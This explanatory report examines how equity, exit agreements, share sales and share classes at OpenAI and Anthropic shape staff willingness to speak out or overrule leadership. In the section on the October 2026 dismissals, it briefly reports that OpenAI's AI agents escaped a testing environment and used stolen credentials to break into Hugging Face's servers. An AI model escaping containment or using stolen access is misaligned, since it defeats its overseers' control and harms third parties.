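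Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points out that the signatories' specific charges were thin. In the New York Times article about the letter, Kokotajlo's only concrete complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Platformer suggests that the signatories' agreements may have prevented them from saying more. This is plausible, because OpenAI had released most former staff from the ban on criticism but still required them to keep its secrets. It is therefore hard to tell from the letter whether the signatories had nothing alarming to report or were not free to report it.

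An OpenAI spokeswoman replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate mattered, but did not accept any of the four requests. Google declined to comment. OpenAI had already promised in May to stop using vested equity against its critics. Anthropic already had an anonymous hotline for staff to report breaches of its safety policy. OpenAI had a phone line for employees' concerns, the "Integrity Line", and members of Congress wrote to Altman about it that August, according to the law firm Orrick (2024). Both were internal channels, and neither company promised to protect anyone who published confidential information.

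### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

One or more anonymous whistleblowers also complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Their lawyers wrote to SEC chair Gary Gensler on 1 July 2024 urging action, and Senator Chuck Grassley's office shared the letter with reporters, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

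The complaint was based on an SEC rule that forbids anyone from impeding reports of possible securities violations to the agency. The rule covers private companies as well as listed ones. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had banned criticism without an exception for reports to the SEC, required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made them give up the rewards that the law offers whistleblowers. According to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements*, their law firm asked the SEC to inspect every such contract, fine OpenAI for each improper one and make it tell past and present staff about their rights.

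Grassley (2024) then wrote to Altman, asking for the revised agreements and the number of times since 2023 that employees had asked permission to give information to federal authorities. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Press Herald (2024) that the company had voided the non-disparagement terms "for all current and former employees" in May. This was not quite accurate, because Kwon's letter to senators that week still made an exception for mutual agreements, as NDTV (2024) reported.

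The SEC does not usually confirm that it is investigating a company, and no penalty against OpenAI over the agreements appears to have become public. A fine would probably have done OpenAI little harm. In January 2024 J.P. Morgan paid $18 million for breaking the same rule, about 0.02 percent of OpenAI's $86 billion valuation at the time. By 2026 penalties were much smaller. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) reports that the shoe retailer Foot Locker paid $148,000 over agreements with 148 former staff, or $1,000 per person. If 300 people had signed OpenAI's agreement, a fine at that rate would be $300,000, roughly one engineer's starting salary.

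### Whether the terms were normal, and whether they mattered

The Foot Locker case supports part of OpenAI's defence, because it shows that other companies also put improper restrictions in their exit agreements. Bloomberg notes that non-disclosure agreements are standard at many technology companies. Companies also often pay departing staff to promise not to criticise their former employer. But they normally offer new money, which employees can refuse without becoming poorer, whereas OpenAI threatened to take back pay that people had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that this was "egregious and unusual".

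OpenAI's other defence was that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, even when people did not sign, and no one has produced a counterexample. But most people did sign, so the company seldom had to decide whether to carry out its threat. A threat can work without being carried out, as when the staff who signed the November letter got Altman back without resigning. Kokotajlo is the best-known person to refuse, and he kept his units. However, before his 60 days had run out, OpenAI publicly promised not to cancel anyone's equity, so his case does not show what would have happened to someone who refused quietly.

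It is hard to say how much criticism the exit agreements suppressed. Barnes wrote that the fear of losing money had never affected her decisions, and that she had sold all her OpenAI equity in 2023. She thought confidentiality agreements did more to keep researchers quiet, as did companies' informal power to stop collaborating with critics or make life harder for critics' friends. Schlatter's case suggests the exit agreements had a stronger effect, since he stayed silent even after OpenAI had released him. People who had the most to lose may also have been especially unlikely to explain their decisions publicly.

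If former employees had been free to speak in November 2023, some might have supported the board's complaint that Altman was not candid. That could have helped the directors, who were unwilling to publish their own evidence.

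## OpenAI after 2024, with larger share sales and a new structure

The equity that OpenAI promised in 2024 not to cancel became far more valuable as the company's valuation rose from $86 billion in the 2023 share sale to $852 billion in the sale it arranged in August 2026.

### Share sales from 2024 to 2026

| Sale | Valuation | Buyer | Total | Limit per seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $157 billion | SoftBank | $1.5 billion | unclear |
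| By August 2025 | $300 billion | SoftBank | $1 billion | unclear |
| October 2025 | $500 billion | Group including Thrive, SoftBank and Dragoneer | $6.6 billion | reportedly $30 million |
| August 2026 | $852 billion | OpenAI itself | about $7 billion | unclear |

The totals for 2024, October 2025 and 2026 come from 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. Clark's *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (2025) reports SoftBank's $1 billion purchase and names the October buyers. Clark wrote while the larger sale was still under negotiation, which is why some articles put that sale at $6 billion.

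Some sources give the wrong valuation for the October 2025 sale. The $300 billion figure comes from two other 2025 deals, SoftBank's $1 billion purchase and a $40 billion funding round that SoftBank led. The $730 billion and $852 billion figures come from the March 2026 funding round, and are OpenAI's valuation excluding and including the $122 billion that investors agreed to invest.

About 75 people reportedly sold the $30 million maximum in October 2025. This figure is less well supported than the sale's total, but if it is correct, they received about $2.25 billion, or about a third of the money. Earlier investors could not sell in that round, so the rest went to other current and former employees with at least two years' service.

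*AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) cites an estimate from The Information that early employees and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic cashed out $14 billion in the five years to June 2026. More than $9 billion of that came from at least eight sales at OpenAI. OpenAI's later buyback, in August, would bring the combined total to about $21 billion. Wilson also cites Carta data that staff at private companies sold roughly $1.7 billion of shares in 2025. That figure cannot cover the whole market, since OpenAI's staff sold almost four times as much in one sale.

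In August 2026 OpenAI used its own money to buy $7 billion of shares from current and former employees (Rahmoune, 2026, *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés*). A sale to outside investors costs the company almost nothing, but this one cost OpenAI nearly twice the $3.7 billion in cash it used up in the first quarter of the year.

In a company buyback, the directors can also promise to complete the sale whoever is chief executive. They couldn't do this in November 2023, when the buyers were outside investors. But the promise would protect only the shares on offer. The $7 billion buyback covered about 0.8 percent of OpenAI's supposed value, and investors would still decide what the rest was worth if the board dismissed the chief executive.

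Staff also still need OpenAI's permission to sell their shares. 金融界 reports that the company has been cracking down on unauthorised sales, such as private transfers through companies set up only to hold shares. A stock market listing would end most of that control, but by August OpenAI was leaning towards waiting until 2027. Altman reportedly told advisers that a valuation below $1 trillion was unacceptable. His view on valuation therefore affects when thousands of employees can sell freely.

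### Former employees against the first restructuring plan

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it wanted to turn its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would own shares in the new company but no longer control it. OpenAI had to restructure by the end of 2025 to receive all of its $40 billion funding round, according to *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025).

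In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked the judge in Musk's lawsuit to let them file a brief against the company. They included Rosie Campbell, who had signed the November letter. The group accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots and betraying the mission that had drawn them there. One of them called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to staff about how much he knew of the exit agreements.

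Less than two weeks later, nine former employees signed the Not for Private Gain letter, along with Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and more than 20 others. Five of the nine had also joined the brief, so 16 former employees took part in one or both. The letter's signatories asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan and keep the nonprofit in control. OpenAI needed both officials' approval, so for once its critics could appeal to people who could block the plan.

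Former staff led because OpenAI could no longer dismiss them and had promised not to touch their vested equity. Many of the people most likely to object had also already left. Meyer (2024) notes in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of those who left, told Fortune (2024) that people who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence faced a "chilling effect" inside the company.

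Current employees had more to gain from the plan. It would make their stakes easier for investors to understand, remove the cap on profits and help bring in the rest of the $40 billion. Former employees who still held equity would gain too, which makes their opposition more credible. Kokotajlo had kept units worth about $2 million. Others may have had no money at stake because they had sold everything, as Beth Barnes had.

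OpenAI's spokesperson suggested another motive by pointing out that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic, a competitor. The open letter's organisers replied that none of its nine former OpenAI signatories worked there, but they did not say whether that was true of everyone who had joined the brief.

Very few current employees took a public position on the plan. Joshua Achiam, a researcher who had criticised the "Right to Warn" letter, was the best-known of them to testify at the Musk trial in May 2026. He appeared for OpenAI but did not testify about the plan. The American Bazaar reports that he described a February 2018 staff meeting at which Musk said Tesla would compete with OpenAI for engineers. Achiam told Musk that his rushed approach to artificial general intelligence was reckless, and Musk called him a jackass.

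Under cross-examination, Achiam confirmed that his stake in OpenAI was worth more than $10 million. Musk's lawyers had a fair point, because Achiam could have lost a great deal of money if Musk had won. But he was describing a meeting of 50 or 60 people, any of whom could have contradicted him. His stake is better evidence of why he might want OpenAI to win than of whether he remembered the meeting correctly.

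The stake also had not kept Achiam quiet. In October 2025, when OpenAI sent subpoenas to nonprofit groups that had criticised it, he objected on X, which he said was "possibly a risk to my whole career". He kept his job and led the Mission Alignment team until February 2026, when OpenAI disbanded it and made him "chief futurist", according to The Next Web. It is unclear whether these changes were related to his post.

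### The structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025

In May 2025 OpenAI gave up its plan to end the nonprofit's control. It said it decided this after talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. The former employees knew the company and probably helped by supplying a detailed argument, but no one needed to threaten to resign, because the attorneys general had the legal power and OpenAI faced a deadline.

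The for-profit company became a public benefit corporation that October. The change turned employees' PPUs into ordinary stock and removed the profit cap. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, exchanged its claim to profits above the cap for 26 percent of the company and a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Microsoft received about 27 percent. The remaining 47 percent went to other investors and to current and former employees, but OpenAI's breakdown did not separate the two groups.

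The change mattered less to most staff than it sounds, because the cap had been far from being reached and the new stock did not let them choose directors. The Foundation can replace the directors it appoints, and its Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model. The attorneys general also required the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions.

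OpenAI therefore still has a board with a charitable mission at the top, but that board now also oversees a large financial stake in the company. At the $730 billion valuation, the Foundation's 26 percent stake is worth about $190 billion, which it plans to spend on its charitable work. If a dismissal halved OpenAI's value, the Foundation would lose about $95 billion. The directors in 2023 could treat a fall in the valuation as the investors' problem, but their successors would have to explain why removing one person benefited humanity more than the grants that money could have paid for.

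### Whether the board could dismiss Altman now

A majority of the company's directors can still legally dismiss the chief executive. When the new structure began, nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so staff who wanted to replace the company's directors would have to persuade mostly the same people. Altman sits on both boards. Both are larger than the six-member board of 2023, so more directors have to agree and keep the plan secret before a board can act.

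Investors have gained a little legal leverage. Delaware law lets shareholders with at least 2 percent of a public benefit corporation sue directors for failing to balance its purposes properly. But courts are reluctant to second-guess directors who dismiss a chief executive in good faith, as the Market Basket ruling illustrates. A dismissal over safety would also fall under the rule that puts the mission first.

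The staff's position has changed more. A fall in OpenAI's value would now cost them far more money, so they have a stronger reason to object. But a threat to leave together would be less credible, because even Microsoft would hesitate to offer to hire everyone again. Since Microsoft put the cost of doing so at $25 billion, OpenAI's valuation has risen about tenfold and its workforce has grown to several times the size.

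The directors would still have to worry about losing the leading researchers, because a rival could hire them for far less than it would cost to hire everyone. Clark reports that Meta was already recruiting from OpenAI with very large pay packages in 2025, and that Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT, was among those who left for Meta.

The board would probably find it somewhat easier than in 2023 to uphold a CEO's dismissal against a letter from the whole staff, but the dismissal would probably cost much more in lost value. The reaction of the researchers closest to the models would matter more than the number of signatures.

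### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed two safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and a safety programme manager, Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate an incident that summer in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, to examine the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

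OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Huo that each had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, but it did not publish the details.

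The three gave different accounts of why OpenAI said it had fired them. Korbak said the company told him it was for how he had communicated with METR, but put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. Wang said the reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email.

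Korbak, Wang and Balesni give more detail in their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Wang had received access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. The department did not, and she later opened a sensitive email by accident, which she reported within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. He said that board members and senior executives knew about the work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

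This account does not rule out OpenAI's. The three wrote that the company was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time", so Korbak could have shared something in good faith that his managers thought he should not have. Wang did open an email not meant for her. But if OpenAI's case rested on clear rules, it could have told each of them in writing which rule they had broken. Legal reasons may explain why it said little in public, but they do not explain why it would tell Korbak so little in private.

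OpenAI had given a similar explanation in the spring of 2024, when it dismissed the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Woo and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, report that it was unclear what either man had leaked. Izmailov had also spent time on the safety team. OpenAI may be stricter with its critics, or safety researchers may break such rules more often because they work with both sensitive findings and outside experts. With only five cases and almost no public evidence about them, it is not possible to tell which explanation is right.

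The three wrote to OpenAI's safety bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. They asked the company to keep its promise to let outside auditors work inside it, to avoid building models that people cannot monitor, and to say clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. They did not ask for their jobs back. An unnamed research leader told staff in a memo that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the recommendations.

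That reply made a collective protest harder to organise. In November 2023 staff could tell whether the board had met their demands by whether Altman was chief executive. This time OpenAI said it accepted the recommendations, and colleagues would have to wait months to see whether it acted on them. They also could not check who was right about the dismissals.

Wang urged employees to "take a stand now", and the joint letter ends with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", the sentence hundreds of employees had posted in support of Altman. Forlini describes a continuing argument inside the company, but neither she nor Huo reports that colleagues wrote a joint letter or threatened to resign. Both wrote within days of the dismissals, so they could have missed private or later protests.

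OpenAI's staff could act together that year. In July, 394 of them had signed a petition on slowing the development of advanced AI, which used Wang's term "pacing". But signing a general petition is much less risky than defending three people whom the company has just accused of misconduct. The dismissals may also have frightened other staff, as the three feared, and silence out of fear would look the same as agreement with OpenAI.

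### Quieter, or freer to leave

Larger stakes that are easier to sell could make employees either more or less willing to resign. They make it affordable to resign on principle, but regular sales also give people a reason to stay for the next one, and companies hold them partly to keep staff. According to Wilson, Javier Avalos, who runs the private markets data firm Caplight, told The Information that companies feel pressure to let employees sell once they have been fully vested for a while.

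The effect should depend on when a person joined. Take the engineer who received a $2 million grant in early 2023, when OpenAI's valuation was $29 billion. At the $730 billion valuation, the grant would be worth

$2 million × 730 / 29 ≈ $50 million,

ignoring the new shares that OpenAI issued in earlier funding rounds, which would make it somewhat less. By August 2026 about seven-eighths of it had vested. This engineer would own $44 million and give up about $6 million by leaving.

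Suppose another engineer joined in January 2026 with a $6 million grant at the $500 billion valuation, vesting monthly over four years. By August the grant would be worth about $8.8 million, of which only $1.3 million had vested. If the engineer left then, they would forfeit the other $7.5 million. Under the two-year rule of the 2025 sale, they could not have sold the vested part either.

The two engineers give up similar amounts if they resign, but only the first is already rich. In October 2025 the first engineer had about $24 million of vested stock and could have sold all of it under a limit of $30 million per seller. Under the $10 million limit of some earlier sales, more than half would have gone unsold. The newer rules therefore make experienced employees, who know the most about OpenAI's models, much freer to leave, but do little for recent recruits.

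Some employees still left OpenAI. TechBriefly (2026), summarising the Financial Times, reports that Jerry Tworek, who had led the development of OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, left in January 2026 after nearly seven years to do research that was "hard to do at OpenAI". Andrea Vallone, who had led safety research on how ChatGPT responds to users in mental distress, joined Anthropic. The economist Tom Cunningham had left in September 2025, complaining of a tension between rigorous analysis and promoting the company.

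KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that in one week of February 2026, a researcher resigned over OpenAI's plans for advertising in ChatGPT and explained why in the New York Times. OpenAI also dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, and she called the accusation "absolutely false".

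None of these people is known to have left because a share sale gave them the money to do so. Tworek and Vallone could have found well-paid work elsewhere whether or not they had sold shares. Critics were also leaving one at a time before the large sales. Half the safety staff had gone by August 2024, before SoftBank bought any shares from employees. Being able to sell more equity may still have made later departures easier.

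The case that equity has made current staff quieter is no stronger. Most of OpenAI's public critics are former employees, which could be because current staff stay quiet to protect their equity. It could also be because critics leave, or because those who stay agree with the company. Achiam criticised OpenAI with more than $10 million at stake, and nearly 400 of his colleagues signed the July petition.

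The two-year rule would allow a better test. In October 2025, employees who had been at OpenAI for 25 months could sell shares and those who had been there for 23 months could not, but the two groups were probably alike in most other ways. The money made people freer to leave if those who could sell resigned more often over the following year, and freer to speak if those who stayed also raised more objections inside the company than colleagues who couldn't sell. OpenAI has records of who sold and who resigned, but its record of who objected may be less complete.

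## Anthropic's staff shareholders before and after its stock market listing

Since November 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, have been able to sell shares on the stock market instead of waiting for the company to arrange a sale. The listing also gave them a vote of their own on some questions about who controls the company, which OpenAI's staff did not have in November 2023.

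Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects most of Anthropic's directors.

### Private sales and the price of waiting

Anthropic pays its staff partly in stock options and restricted stock units. While it was private, it let them sell only occasionally. According to press reports at the time, a 2025 buyback let people with at least two years' service sell up to a fifth of their equity, to a maximum of $2 million each, at a valuation of $61.5 billion.

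The next sale, in early 2026, valued Anthropic at $350 billion. Investors offered to buy $5 billion to $6 billion of shares, but employees sold less than that. Perhaps they expected the price to keep rising, since anyone who sold in 2025 had seen the valuation rise more than fivefold. They may also have been waiting for the listing, or keeping shares they meant to give away. These employees were not desperate for cash, and many chose to keep a financial risk they could have reduced.

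The shares that Anthropic's staff had kept became much more valuable. On 10 November Anthropic proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026), and about a week later it sold shares at $83. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, about 4.3 times its valuation in the staff sale.

This total depends on which shares are counted. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives 13.4 billion shares outstanding, which are worth $1.1 trillion. A total of $1.5 trillion implies about 18 billion shares, so it must include shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, such as those behind staff options. Valuations of private companies usually count promised shares too, so $1.5 trillion is the better figure to compare with $350 billion.

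An individual employee's shares did not gain 4.3 times, because Anthropic sold new shares along the way and each old share became a smaller part of the company. Investors put in $30 billion in February, which took the valuation from $350 billion to $380 billion. They put in another $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). The listing and a private sale alongside it brought in about $117 billion more after fees, as Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports. The gain per share was therefore roughly

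4.3 × (350 / 380) × (900 / 965) × (1,383 / 1,500) ≈ 3.4.

An employee who kept $1 million of stock in early 2026 had about $3.4 million at the offer price, or somewhat less after counting new staff grants and the shares Anthropic set aside for charity. Staff gave up as much as $2.4 billion in gains for each $1 billion of stock they sold then.

### Shares promised to charity

Many of Anthropic's employees have promised part of their equity to charity. The company's early job advertisements offered to match such gifts at three to one, on up to half of an employee's equity grant. By 2024 the advertised match had fallen to one to one, on up to a quarter of the grant, and later advertisements mention matching without giving a ratio. Chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company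 had committed to match them.

Under the early terms, an employee with a $2 million grant who gave the maximum would keep $1 million and give $1 million. The company would add $3 million, so charities would get $4 million. Under the later terms, the same employee giving the maximum would keep $1.5 million, and charities would get $1 million.

It might seem that people who have given away half their shares should care half as much about the share price. Whether they do depends on how much they value the money that goes to charity. Suppose an employee with a stake *S* gives away a fraction *g*, the company adds *m* shares for each share given, and the employee values a dollar in a charity's hands at *a* times a dollar kept. To that employee the stake is worth

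*S* × [(1 − *g*) + *a* × *g* × (1 + *m*)].

With half the grant pledged and a three-to-one match, this is *S* × (0.5 + 2*a*), which is more than *S* whenever *a* is above a quarter. Someone with a lower *a* would have had no reason to pledge, because they would value four dollars going to charity less than the one dollar they gave up. Anyone who pledges freely therefore has at least as much reason to care about the share price as before. If the price halves, our employee loses $500,000 and the charities lose $2 million.

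There are exceptions. Some people may have pledged because their colleagues did. Others may have meant it in 2022 but become less generous since, and because the pledge still binds them, the share price matters less to them. Pledging can also make the share price matter more, because personal wealth has diminishing returns. An employee's tenth million changes their life much less than the first, but a tenth million for malaria nets may do nearly as much good as the first.

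So promising equity to charity mostly redirects the money, but it can also change how an employee weighs a fall in the share price. An employee who gives to AI safety research wants both the donation and a cautious board to make AI safer. They can ask whether a decision that costs the research $2 million makes AI safer by more than $2 million of research would, a comparison that someone saving for a house can't make. The donor may still decide in favour of the share price with a clear conscience, believing that the research would do more for safety.

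The founders have pledged much larger sums. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), each of the seven owns about 240 million shares and has promised to give away 80 percent of their equity. At $83 a share, each stake is worth about $19.9 billion, of which $15.9 billion is for charity. A founder who has kept the pledge would still have about $4 billion that depends on the share price.

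Anthropic has also tied its own giving to its value. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5 percent of the company's shares to a new Public Benefit Fund and allows the board to add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in value above a baseline. The initial 846.8 million shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. If the company's value rose by half and the board added the shares, the fund would own 7 percent of the company instead of 5 percent, and its holding would slightly more than double in value. Directors who slow the company down on safety grounds will have to accept that the fund shrinks too, much as OpenAI's directors must with their Foundation.

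### When staff can sell

Companies that go public usually impose a lock-up, a period in which employees and earlier investors agree not to sell their shares. Before its listing, Anthropic was considering longer lock-ups than usual while letting existing holders sell some stock in the offering, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*.

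The final terms let current and former employees, consultants, and officers and directors other than the founders sell up to 315 million shares between them on the first day of trading. MarketWatch found these terms in the prospectus, the document that describes a company to buyers of its shares. At $83 each, the shares were worth $26 billion, almost twice the $14 billion that early staff and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic together had cashed out in five years. It is not yet known how many were sold.

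The next dates cover other locked-up holders as well as staff:

| Date | Further shares that may be sold |
|---|---|
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |

More follow after each set of quarterly results until every share is free.

After the listing, Anthropic's employees could watch their shares lose value quickly. The shares opened at $111.50 on the first day of trading and stood at about $88 by the end of that week. On 4 December, Fortune reported that they were about 45 percent above the offer price. An employee's 50,000 shares would therefore have fallen from $5.6 million to $4.4 million within days, then risen to about $6 million.

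Staff also face a new restriction under insider trading law, which forbids them to sell shares while they know something important that the public does not. For example, an engineer who learned that the board was about to dismiss the chief executive could not sell until the news was public.

### Who votes

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of the prospectus, sets out five classes of stock.

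| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, staff | One per share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1 percent of the total on general matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
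| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |

On general matters, the Class A shares together have 49.9 percent of the vote, however many there are, and there were about 7.73 billion after the listing. The founders own about 1.68 billion of them, so if they vote these the same way as the Class F shares, they control about 61 percent of the vote. The 315 million shares that staff and others could sell on the first day carry about 2 percent. Options and restricted stock units carry no votes until they become shares, and an employee who sells a Class A share gives up its vote.

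The founders can give away nearly all their stock without losing control, because Class F is separate from their other shares. Lichtenberg calculates that each can part with 98 percent and keep a say in how Class F votes. Class F lapses only after the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, points out that any four of the group's seven members can decide the vote. The seven include Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, but not Benjamin Mann, whom people often call a co-founder.

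If the founders cannot reach a majority, Class F votes in the same proportions as Class A. Seven members voting yes or no always produce a majority, so this rule matters mainly if one of them leaves or abstains.

### How stockholders can overrule the trust

In September 2023, Anthropic said that a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and that the majority required would rise as the trust gained power. The company said it was experimenting with an untried structure and needed a way to correct mistakes. Critics replied that the trust's strength depended on the size of that majority, which Anthropic did not publish.

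*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an October 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, examined the company's charter as it stood before the listing and found no way for other shareholders to override the trust. The trust's special share could be converted into an ordinary one only if the trust agreed. The post concluded that the override rule must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

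Anthropic described the rule as applying to stockholders in general and made no exception for employees, so shares that staff owned presumably counted towards the majority like anyone else's. Their options and unvested units would not have. On that reading, staff had some influence as part owners but no power as a group to trigger or block the rule.

The listing changed this. The Information had reported in September, according to Business Standard, that employees would receive special stock to cast tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, describes the Class E votes in the prospectus as covering "specified protections". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, is more definite about their purpose, reading the filing as letting the founders "with the employees" overrule the trust.

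If that is right, the founders cannot do it without the employees. Staff used to be a few stockholders among many, and now they hold something close to a veto. Outside investors and the trustees cannot take it from them by buying shares, because Class E stock does not trade and comes with the job. An employee who has sold or given away every Class A share would apparently still hold Class E stock.

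The outcome depends heavily on how Anthropic counts these votes. If each person had one vote, recent recruits would have most of the influence because the company is growing fast. They joined on the less generous matching terms and have the most unvested equity. If votes rose with length of service, the decision would rest with people who joined when Anthropic was a small, safety-minded startup, and who are now the richest employees and the closest to the founders. The required majority also matters. The founders would have to persuade half the company if a bare majority of staff were enough, but a fairly small group of employees could protect the trust if the threshold were 85 percent.

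### Reporting channels and Anthropic's own non-disparagement clauses

Popular AI notes that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy under Anthropic's prospectus, so they influence the company mainly by choosing directors. Both the trustees and the directors need employees to tell them when something has gone wrong.

Anthropic already had an anonymous hotline for staff when the October 2024 version of its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, added protection from retaliation and a way to pass reports up to the board. Since January 2026, a California law has also required the largest AI developers to give safety staff an anonymous channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share reports with directors at least once a quarter. An employee can therefore get a complaint about a founder to a board on which the trust's appointees hold most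 of the seats.

The listing gave employees another way to report problems. American law requires the audit committee of a listed company to accept anonymous complaints about accounting, and it protects employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders. These rules could cover some safety concerns. In its filing, as Lichtenberg quotes it, Anthropic warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". If the company told shareholders that it had a safeguard and an engineer knew that it did not, the engineer could report that the company had misled investors, even if it had broken no AI law.

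Anthropic has restricted criticism by former employees, however. In mid-2024, weeks after Vox exposed OpenAI's exit agreements, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic had also asked some departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's seven founders, replied on the forum in July that the company had included such terms by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said that this conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had begun removing the terms in June.

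McCandlish also said that Anthropic had never tied the terms to vested equity, so an employee who refused to sign lost only a severance payment. He said that anyone who had signed was free to disclose it and that the company would not enforce the agreements against people raising safety concerns. But he acknowledged that some of the agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention them, and Anthropic began to drop them only after OpenAI's caused a scandal.

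The October 2024 policy turned his assurance into a rule. It says that Anthropic will not use non-disparagement terms in ways that could discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public, and that people may disclose any such clause they have signed. Confidentiality agreements still apply, and Beth Barnes thought these did more than non-disparagement terms to keep OpenAI's researchers quiet.

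### If the trust's directors dismissed the chief executive

Suppose Anthropic's safety staff report that a new model is too dangerous to release, the chief executive plans to release it anyway, and the trustees side with the staff. This is plausible, because some employees already fear that the strongest internal models are unsafe to release.

The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, so they first need a majority of the board. According to loops, the board had seven seats before the listing. The trust could fill four of them, but one of those four was vacant. The chief executive could break a tie, so the trust's three directors would have lost a vote against the other three. Before calling a vote, the trustees would have to fill the empty seat and replace any of their appointees who disagreed, which takes time and might reveal the plan.

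Once four directors have voted out the chief executive, the founders can threaten that everybody will leave, as OpenAI's employees did in November 2023, or ask employees to use their Class E votes to overrule the trust.

Voting is much easier for staff than threatening to resign. Nobody has to find another job or give up unvested shares, and no outside employer has to make an offer. An offer to hire everyone would also cost far more than in 2023. Anthropic's lock-ups cover 15.5 billion shares, but only about 12.3 billion of the shares outstanding came from before the offering or the private sale. At least 3.2 billion must therefore be promised through options, restricted stock units and convertible notes. If unvested staff equity made up a tenth of those, it would cost about $27 billion to replace, slightly more than Microsoft's estimate for the whole of OpenAI.

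Anthropic's trustees also couldn't hold out against a shareholder vote, as OpenAI's directors could have held out against their staff's threat to resign. If the founders and enough employees voted against them, the trustees would lose their powers even if they objected.

But a vote could also save the trust, because a secret ballot would remove the pressure that the November letter put on late signers. Employees could sign a public letter supporting the chief executive and still vote to keep the trust.

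There are good reasons to expect staff to back the trust. Many joined Anthropic because it promised to put safety first, and the trust is designed to hold the company to that promise when keeping it costs the company money. In this example, colleagues made the complaint, so staff would not have to take the word of strangers. Employees who have sold shares can afford to see the price fall, and those who disagree with the dismissal can sell more once the news is public and their lock-up allows it.

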